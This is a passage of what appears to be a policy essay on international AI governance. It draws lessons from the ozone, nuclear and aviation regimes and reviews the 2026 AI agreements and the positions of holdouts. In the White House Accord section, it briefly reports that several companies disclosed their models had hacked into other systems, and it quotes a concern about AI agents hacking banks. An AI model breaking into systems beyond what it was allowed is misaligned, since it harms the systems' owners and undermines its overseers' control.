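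The first step was also small. The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol* required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s, and gave developing countries a ten-year grace period. Scientists later calculated that with these cuts alone, chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising for decades. But the parties tightened the limits twice in five years.

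| Meeting | What rich countries owed on the original five CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve production and use from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Stop by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Stop by 1996 |

When the parties agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they had only a credible theory and a worrying hole in the ozone layer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus on the risk among the conditions that made the protocol work, but that consensus was present only at the later meetings in London and Copenhagen. Negotiators on AI, who also have incomplete evidence, can take some encouragement from this. The 1987 deal did not need to be adequate, because it included a way for the parties to make it stricter.

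### Tightening duties without a new treaty

The parties need an amendment to add a new substance to the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They need only an adjustment to change the amounts and dates for a listed substance, and an adjustment binds every party without ratification.

Under the *Montreal Protocol*, adjustments must be based on the treaty's scientific and technical assessments, and parties must see a proposal at least six months before they decide on it. They may vote only as a last resort, after trying to reach consensus. The change normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice, according to the clause quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. So a proposal can bind almost every country in little more than a year. Amendments are slower. The Kigali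 Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which replaced the older gases and do not harm ozone but warm the climate. It came into force in 2019, and by July 2026, 25 of the 198 parties had not ratified it.

The voting rule has changed too. At first an adjustment needed two thirds of the votes, from countries that together made up at least half the total consumption of the gases. In London the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among the developing countries and among the rest, as the amendment's text from the Ozone Secretariat shows. If about 150 developing countries and 50 others all vote, the developing countries can reach two thirds alone, but still need 26 of the others. The parties have never had to use this rule. As of July 2026 they had not voted on anything, according to the treaty's executive secretary.

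For AI, the choice between these rules would affect which countries could block a change. If supporters had to account for half of the world's AI computing power, the United States, with about 75%, could block any change, while China, with about 15%, could not. If a change needed a majority of the countries with frontier developers, and only the United States and China counted, either could block it.

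An AI agreement could put its lasting duties, such as what developers must measure and what they must do above a threshold, in a main text that parliaments ratify. The thresholds would go in an annex that the parties could adjust. The Montreal Protocol's timetable would still be too slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI, so a notice period of a month or two would be better.

Governments would also have to make sure their own courts accept rules made this way. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for a pesticide was not law that American courts could enforce.

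### Asking engineers what is possible

The protocol has three standing panels. One covers the science of the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of losing it. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports on which substitutes exist and what they cost. Many of its members have come from industries that use the gases.

These members often knew about easy cuts that officials had missed. Fire-safety engineers pointed out that much of the halon gas in extinguishing systems escaped during tests and training, not fires, so users could cut emissions without losing protection. Rich countries stopped producing halons by 1994. In a 2003 history of the treaty, the policy scholar Edward Parson gives this technical work much of the credit for the speed of the cuts. Companies had a reason to help, since the first to find a substitute could sell it to everyone else. The approach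 worked less well for the pesticide methyl bromide, because growers had more to lose. American strawberry farmers kept getting exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline.

AI has no equivalent of the technology panel. The UN's scientific panel assesses risks and opportunities, but nobody has the job of telling governments each year which safeguards developers could adopt and what they would cost. Company engineers would be valuable on such a panel. They would have conflicts of interest, but if one company's engineers called a safeguard impossible, engineers from a rival that already used it could correct them.

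The timing of the science panel's work is also worth copying. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a new assessment comes out every four years, with contributions from hundreds of experts. For the 2026 edition, outside reviewers saw drafts in April, and the summary was due in September, two months before the parties' annual meeting. An AI panel has to report more often, but it can still publish in time for delegates to read its findings before they decide.

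### Trade and money

The parties agreed to ban trade in the controlled gases with countries that stayed out, so a country could not profit by refusing to join and supplying everyone else. They can also restrict trade with a member that breaks the rules, but did not do so until November 2025, when they suspended trade with North Korea in HCFCs, a group of gases that replaced CFCs.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $1 million on new equipment anyway, and ozone-safe equipment cost $1.3 million, the fund would pay the extra $300,000. China then joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

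Donors and recipients still argue about the fund's size. In 2026 the technology panel estimated that it needed $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. The United States said the panel had costed "maximalist" scenarios, while China and others wanted the fund to match the panel's figures. In November the parties settled on $695 million, just over half the low estimate, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The unspent balance supports the donors' complaint that earlier estimates were too high, but the panel gave both sides a common calculation to argue about.

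A fund for AI could work on the same principle. Camelli and de Mooij, citing a UN agency's report, write that more than 150 countries have none of the major computing hubs for AI. They propose a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme as part of a wider plan for access to computing power, data and skills. Donors who refuse to pay for data centres might still pay the extra cost of safety, such as testing a medical system in Tigrinya or training a regulator's staff. The ozone panel also deducts 15% from its estimates for manufacturing to allow for foreign-owned factories. An AI fund would need a similar deduction, or it could end up subsidising American and Chinese cloud companies.

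### What the ozone treaty achieved

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The gases last for decades, so the atmosphere responds slowly. Their level above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Scientists estimated in 2022 that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

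A single year's results can mislead. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) reported that the hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its greatest extent, and could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had stayed at their peak level. Similarly, one year without a serious AI accident would be little evidence that an agreement was working.

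One gap in the protocol is an exemption that lets companies use the controlled gases as raw materials for other chemicals. The gases used this way leak in larger amounts than scientists expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that these leaks, along with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The parties put off a decision on the exemption in November 2025.

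Independent measurement has been essential. In 2018 scientists reported that the level of one banned gas, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than expected. A year later, other scientists traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. China's government cracked down and emissions fell. Air samples revealed the problem because they measure actual emissions. No national report had done so, since countries report what they believe or admit they produce.

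This system is now under strain. WMO has warned that the ability to track the recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). For HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, measured levels don't match the emissions that countries report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis of this mismatch, but could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. A year earlier they failed to fill the seats on the committee that examines breaches and had to hold a special meeting to do so. The treaty is still a success, but an AI institution could fail in the same way if its members keep the rules but stop paying for the measurements those rules depend on.

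### Why CFCs were easier to give up

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in some ways. A small number of companies make it, most of them in two countries, so a few decisions could change a lot. That happened with CFCs in 1988, when DuPont, the largest producer, promised to phase them out.

But DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the substitutes, whereas AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. No substitute offers everything a frontier model does without the danger, although safer training methods might one day come close.

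Countries' incentives were different too. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion by 2165, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. It estimated that if the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefit would still be $1,363 billion, or 65 times the cost. The United States could therefore gain from acting without trusting other countries to do the same. With AI, a country that holds back alone may lose a military or economic lead to a rival, and the rival's systems could still cause the accident it fears.

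AI also has civilian and military uses that are hard to separate. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced an easier version of this problem with asthma inhalers that contained CFCs, and allowed them as an exception until alternatives were available. An inspector can recognise an inhaler, but would find it much harder to tell whether a company is training a model to design medicines or weapons, especially since the same model could do both.

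CFCs mix into the air, where any country with the right instruments can measure them, but a model running in a private data centre leaves no such trace. An AI agreement can copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule, technology panel and fund, but it needs another way to verify compliance.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for verification. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets out states' commitments, and the agency checks that they are kept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this division of labour as a precedent for AI.

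Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The method is good at catching tampering with declared material, but for a long time it was poor at finding anything undeclared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 140 countries have since accepted it.

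The other limit is that inspectors have no power to make a government comply, as the case of North Korea shows. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The governments that did have power over North Korea could not agree on how to use it.

The biggest problem with using the IAEA as a model for AI is whom it inspects. Its compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would have to start with those two countries. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles. Each country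 stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, an arrangement more like the evaluators now working in Anthropic's offices than like IAEA inspections.

The agency also needed political conditions that took a long time to develop. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but the NPT, which gave the agency a broad duty to inspect, came into force only in 1970. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

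#### Does the comparison help?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits: software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead AI development, the technology changes faster than institutions do, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has united governments about the danger of AI.

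Some works are more hopeful. Mauricio Baker, for example, argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on AI chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers, and if governments developed the methods early. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that a trained model can be copied and sent anywhere, which has no direct nuclear parallel. Counting chips could therefore help show who is training a large model, but it would be far less useful once someone has leaked or published the model.

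Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is valuable even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts and warnings about what won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but the selection of works favours it. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so writers who think the comparison useless were unlikely to appear. For negotiators, the warnings are the most useful part. An AI plan that freezes one country's lead, as the Baruch Plan seemed to, will probably fail for the same reason that plan did.

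### Auditing governments instead of companies

Airliners cross borders, so every country needs some assurance that foreign pilots and aircraft are safe. ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets standards to provide it. Its council of 36 governments adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that can't meet a standard must tell the others how its own rules differ. Countries usually have to act to accept an international rule, but under ICAO's system doing nothing counts as acceptance.

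ICAO audits the national regulators that inspect airlines, not the airlines themselves. In 2015 its auditors had serious concerns about how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and that June ICAO published a formal warning. Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The auditors found the fault, but the prospect of losing routes gave Thailand an urgent reason to fix it.

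This took decades to develop. ICAO began work in 1947 but made safety audits compulsory only in 1999, after the United States had started checking foreign regulators itself and could bar the airlines they oversaw from expanding. Flying has become far safer over that period, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much the audits helped.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar body for AI. It would certify governments instead of companies, and members would refuse imports that depended on AI from countries without a certificate. The body would therefore not have to inspect every developer, and governments could keep some secrets. However, most countries still have no AI regulator to audit. It would also be hard to tell whether a foreign product relied on AI from an uncertified country, whereas airport staff know where a plane has come from.

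### How multi-stakeholder bodies have performed

Governments run the ozone, nuclear and aviation bodies. Some negotiators would prefer an institution that companies and civil society help to run, but two studies suggest caution.

In 2020 MSI Integrity published an assessment of 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, including the Forest Stewardship Council. The nonprofit, which had studied such initiatives for a decade, concluded that they had been useful for discussion and building trust but had failed to protect people from abuses or get them compensation. By its count, only about one in eight had people whom companies might harm on its governing board. The study mostly examined the initiatives' design, such as whether they had complaint procedures and independent monitoring. It did not compare what happened to workers or villagers with and without an initiative,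 so it can show that a body lacks the tools to hold companies to account, but not how much difference the body made.

In 2016, the political scientists Philipp Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg reported on a database of more than 300 partnerships, most of them launched around the UN's 2002 summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg. Researchers compared what each partnership had promised with what it had visibly produced. About 38% were inactive or had no measurable output, and another 26% were doing things unrelated to their stated goals. Little more than a third did work that at least partly matched their promises. The method could miss partnerships whose work wasn't visible, and it measured outputs such as reports and training courses rather than their benefits.

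The two studies are a reasonable guide to what happens when a summit announces a new initiative without staff, a budget or a way to measure results, as AI summits often do. They are not a fair test of a well-funded body with legal backing, because the partnerships they examined were voluntary and many were small. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives in November 2025.

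### The candidates for AI

The UN's Global Dialogue has the widest membership but can't adopt rules, so the four priorities Guterres set out at its first session can't become binding there. IISD (2026) lists them as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, and its mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027.

Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to lead to a single framework with six annexes, on subjects from testing frontier models to AI in public services. They argue that complex fields such as climate and health advanced only when governments combined scattered efforts in this way. A more cautious version would follow the ozone treaties, in which governments first agreed on a general framework and then put binding limits on just eight gases. If six annexes had to move together, a dispute over election disinformation could hold up an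 agreement on testing. It would be better to let each annex come into force when it is ready.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which is likely to be based in Shanghai, had 29 signatories in July 2026. Speakers at an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and said the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. They also thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The experts met within days of the signing, so their judgment may be premature. The organisation could still become a useful channel for training and technology, but it can't set limits for most frontier developers without the United States as a member.

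The third candidate is the network of national AI institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. Its members have tested models together and learned early on that small differences in method could change the results. This work is necessary because a common threshold is of little use if two laboratories measure the same model differently. The network has no treaty and no power over companies, and China is not a member. In December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which may make it easier for governments that dislike talk of AI risk to stay.

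| Job | Best model elsewhere | UN panel and Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Ozone panels | Yes, with a yearly report | No clear commitment yet | Partly, through joint tests |
| Set standards | ICAO, Montreal adjustments | Can discuss them but not adopt them | No clear commitment yet | Test methods only, all voluntary |
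| Verify compliance | IAEA, air sampling for ozone | No | No clear commitment yet | Members can test models if companies agree |
| Share benefits | Multilateral Fund | On the agenda, but without a fund | Its main offer, with few details | Shares some expertise |
| Settle disputes | No strong model | No | No clear commitment yet | No |

The UN panel could assess the evidence, the institutes could develop the tests, and a technology panel could report on safeguards and their costs. One expert at the July discussion saw the UN's role as coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks. But somebody still has to adopt the thresholds, verify compliance and run a fund, and coordination isn't enough when no existing body does those jobs.

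A small treaty among the governments that matter most could fill the gap. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 parties had ratified it, together representing two thirds of the world's consumption of the gases it controlled. If an AI treaty applied the two-thirds rule to AI computing power, it could take effect without China but not without the United States. To require both, the treaty would need a threshold above 85%, because all countries other than China together hold about that share. Either country could then block the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it.

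The treaty should start with a duty as modest as the 1987 cuts. Participants in the July discussion suggested that the United States and China could cooperate on responding to incidents with open-weight models. A duty to warn each other of such incidents within 24 hours would not slow either country down, and it would give both some practice at reporting and checking before they negotiated limits.

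The May 2027 session coincides with the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, which gives governments an obvious opportunity to renew the Dialogue's mandate. If they let it lapse, the scientific panel would continue without the forum that the General Assembly created to discuss its findings. A renewal could also let the Dialogue send specific proposals to governments that are ready to negotiate, giving its members work between its two-day meetings.

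## Dealing with governments and companies that refuse to sign

If a treaty depends on both the United States and China, either could stop it by staying out. A party that refuses to join and whose participation matters is called a holdout. The chair of the negotiations can weaken the text until the holdout signs, or keep the duties strong and go ahead without it.

### A weak text for all or a strong one for some

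India, which hosted the AI summit in February 2026, held back the New Delhi Declaration for a day to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, as endorsing it, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. But the signatories promised almost nothing. They mostly "take note" of platforms and guidelines, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text.

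Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the US signature as a sign that AI companies approved of the text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought it mattered most that governments had made any commitments at all, and wanted them to turn these into binding law. The ozone treaties are a precedent for this, since they began with research and required no cuts at first. But their parties had a procedure for tightening the limits, which the New Delhi signatories lack.

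One rough way to compare the options is to estimate an agreement's effect as the share of frontier AI it covers multiplied by how much it cuts the risk from the models it covers. The shares below use the UN panel's figures for computing power (75% in the United States, 15% in China), and the cuts in risk are invented.

| Who signs | Share covered | Cut in risk from covered models | Overall cut |
|---|---|---|---|
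| Everyone, weak text | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Everyone except the US and China, strong text | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Everyone except China, strong text | 85% | 50% | 42.5% |

Even without the United States and China, the strong text does better than the weak one, unless developers move at least 60% of the covered work to those two countries. The chair could weaken the duties by almost nine tenths to win the US signature and still do better than by going ahead without either country. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, but the example shows why a chair might give up more for one signature than for 50 others.

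Weakening a text can also lose signatures. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025, citing a lack of practical clarity on global governance and concerns about national security, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The United States refused because it thought regulation could hold back innovation. Wording that satisfied one of them might have pushed the other further away. (Britain signed the vaguer New Delhi text a year later, so clarity was probably not its only concern.)

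### Leaders also have to win at home

A government may refuse a deal that its leader likes. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other but also need support from the people at home who can block the result. These may be legislators, generals, ministries or party colleagues, and they may never hold a formal vote. Putnam called the set of deals that would get enough support at home a country's "win-set". An agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

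Suppose two countries are negotiating how long companies must wait before they use a new model to help build the next one. Country A's leader would accept 90 days, but its legislature would pass no more than 45. Country B's security officials insist on at least 30. The leaders can agree on any period from 30 to 45 days. If A's legislature would pass no more than 20, the leaders could not reach a deal, even if both wanted one.

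A small win-set can also be an advantage. As long as A's legislature will accept no more than 45 days, A's leader can tell B that asking for 60 is pointless. If the legislature would accept 80, agreement gets easier, but A's leader loses that argument and may end up with a longer wait. Delegates therefore have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, and the other side should check their claims with independent experts on that country's politics before conceding.

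Climate talks show how a legislature can keep a country out of a treaty and how negotiators can work around that. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. Negotiators agreed on such a treaty in Kyoto that December, and President Clinton never sent it to the Senate. In Paris in 2015, American negotiators insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in a clause on rich countries' emissions targets, which let President Obama join without a Senate vote. But a later president could also leave without one, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and left again.

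Putnam distinguished leaders who break a deal because it suits them from leaders who cannot deliver what they promised. Penalties may deter the first group but do little about the second. The other side may do better to offer those leaders something they can show to doubters at home.

### Five agreements of 2026

The year's main agreements range from a published text to one minister's description of a conversation.

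| Agreement | Who accepted it | What they owe | Deadlines | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Nothing specific | None | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls and audits of frontier models | 31 December 2026 for safety teams and auditors, 31 January 2027 for minimum standards | Internal team, outside auditor, committee of the company's board |
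| Paris Call, 9 November | At first six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, sharing of information about incidents, support for outside testing "where appropriate" | None | No body to check compliance |
| Shenzhen understandings, 19 November | The United States and China | By US accounts, guardrails and human involvement in military decisions | None announced | None announced |
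| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Issued by a summit of more than 250 delegates | Governments, companies and funders should invest in poorer countries' AI capacity | None announced | None announced |

The White House Accord, the only agreement with dates, came from the government most opposed to regulation. The two-page text creates no legal duties, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Its signatories still accepted a specific system in which the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and independent directors receive the reports. They also agreed that models should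 not hack into other systems, after several of them had disclosed that their own models had done so.

Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had promised to have their teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies made these hires, but they will find the audits harder to judge because the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

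#### The wording of the Paris Call

In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit fairly firmly to installing shutdown mechanisms for the models they control, including during training and internal use. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing could argue that refusal is its existing practice.

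In the Paris Call, governments commit to offering whistleblowers safe channels. All the signatories commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but the text doesn't specify who must report what, or how soon. They see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements, but for a new one they propose only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained the Call was too weak, and that the companies accepted no common limits on risk.

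Governments published slightly different versions of the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification. The Dutch list of signatories has three more countries than the Canadian list but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. These differences may only reflect late editing, but a convener who keeps a text open for signature should publish dated versions so that everyone can tell who accepted which words.

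#### What officials said about Shenzhen and Bridgetown

The most important claim about Shenzhen comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the day after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how such an agreement would work.

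BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety. In China's account, quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. Until both governments publish the same wording, a negotiator should treat the Shenzhen meeting as a sign of willingness. In 2024 the White House did put in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

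The Bridgetown meeting, too, produced more than a written call. The Call to Action concerned investment, while Guterres separately asked UN members to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, as quoted by allAfrica. Officials described other outcomes, though officials tend to stress the ones they wanted. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported. Finland's minister said the summit had heeded a call for such control by the leaders of Finland and Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

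### What the United States objects to

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly was ready to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI without a vote. The United States asked for a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

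The objection exaggerates the panel's powers, because the panel cannot regulate anything. But the worry makes sense for the United States, which has three quarters of the computing power and one vote in 193. If the panel's findings became the basis for rules, countries with no frontier developers could help write them for American companies.

About a week later, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this as choosing national sovereignty over global governance. The United States then signed the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk noted that the declaration's emphasis on industry-led measures fits the administration's position. Bessent took part in the Paris meeting in November, but the United States did not sign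 the Call.

This record suggests Washington will accept voluntary texts that favour innovation and resist permanent bodies it does not control. Drafters who want its signature could give tasks to national institutes instead of a new UN office. They could also use Washington's vocabulary, which requires no concession on substance. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

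### What China and developing countries want

China usually presents itself as the power that wants rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi, on a visit to the White House in September, called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs. After the UN vote, China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Chinese diplomats offer to help other countries narrow the "intelligence gap", and contrast this offer with an exclusive club. The World AI Cooperation Organization is part of the offer.

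China did not sign the Paris Call. It may be reluctant to accept limits designed by governments that are also trying to restrict its access to chips, and the United States tightened its export controls just before the Shenzhen summit. Tanner and colleagues summarised a July discussion in which experts disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. The experts noted that categories of risk from the international safety reports already appear in Chinese AI law. That gives negotiators some common wording to start from.

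Developing countries seldom refuse to sign. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN bloc of developing countries, asked for frameworks that guarantee its members "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. According to Xinhua, Mottley argued at Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people. She also thinks an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacks a bank in Barbados.

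Developing countries mainly want computing power and skills. Participants at Bridgetown proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Civil society coalitions want "a global facility for public compute" for researchers in poorer countries, according to Third World Network. If rich countries offer testing rules without this help, developing countries may sign but lack the means to comply, and a list of signatories won't show that.

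### Why companies join or hold out

A company that delays a model while its rivals carry on may lose customers and staff. It may therefore oppose a promise that binds only itself but support a law that binds everyone. Competition law discourages companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down.

Signing also carries legal risks. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, so company lawyers prefer hedged wording such as "should" and "where appropriate". The Paris signatories also recognise a need for laws that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Some companies would welcome that certainty, but others would rather leave the question open.

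A company may also lose customers by joining. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer with large defence contracts would therefore need to read any text on military AI carefully.

A company that refuses to sign one text may sign another. Google and Meta accepted the White House Accord but stayed out of the Paris Call. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after King Charles III invited developers to Scotland. Google evidently does not object to voluntary principles as such, so the French organisers could ask which clause or forum deterred it.

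#### Pressure from the staff

Chief executives also negotiate at two levels, since they need the support of their boards, investors and employees. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It made sense to address the government, because a company that slowed down alone would face the competitive problem again. Employees also have leverage over their employers, because a company that loses its best researchers cannot quickly replace them.

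#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, follows the September call for a slowdown with a proposed US law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

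According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules for its own benefit. Sacks has a point about costs, which can favor large companies. If risk assessments and testing cost each company $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. Legislators could largely remove this advantage by exempting small companies, as California did for SB 53's heavier duties.

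It is harder to argue that the waiting period favors Anthropic, because it would not widen the leading company's lead. Suppose that company reaches a new level of capability 60 days before its closest American rival, and both must wait 75 days before using their models for research. The leader starts on day 75 and the rival on day 135, so the lead is still 60 days.

If the leading company must wait 75 days before starting AI-assisted research, a foreign company that does not have to wait could start first. A foreign company 200 days behind would start on day 200, well after the leader, but one only 50 days behind would start on day 50 and get 25 days of AI-assisted research before the leader is allowed any. The United States could therefore adopt a short wait alone while its lead is long, but would need an agreement with China once the lead became shorter than the wait. This assumes that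 American companies' lead over Chinese ones can be measured, and that nobody steals the model in the meantime.

Amodei could sincerely fear an accident and also run a company that benefits from the law. Legislators should therefore look beyond his motives and examine who writes the tests, who is exempt and whether a new competitor could afford to comply.

### Five ways to deal with a holdout

#### Start a small club

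A few willing parties can agree and let others join later. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began coordinating their nuclear exports in 1975. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. The founders controlled most of what buyers wanted, so their rules mattered from the start.

The Paris Call grew from six countries to 18 heads of state and government in two weeks, by Macron's count. The US and Chinese governments have not signed, however, so it depends on the American companies that did. France can still work around a government's refusal, because Anthropic and OpenAI can install shutdown mechanisms even if the US government doesn't sign.

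Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both holdouts, so the text may become weaker. It will also compete with the Carolina Principles, a non-binding US framework that all G20 members have endorsed and that favours light regulation and no new regulators.

A club places little burden on its members at first, but it can harden into a bloc. In July, experts were already worried that the US supply-chain initiative Pax Silica and China's new organisation would deepen the split between the two powers. A club has failed if it grows only by lowering its requirements for each new member.

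#### Reserve benefits for members

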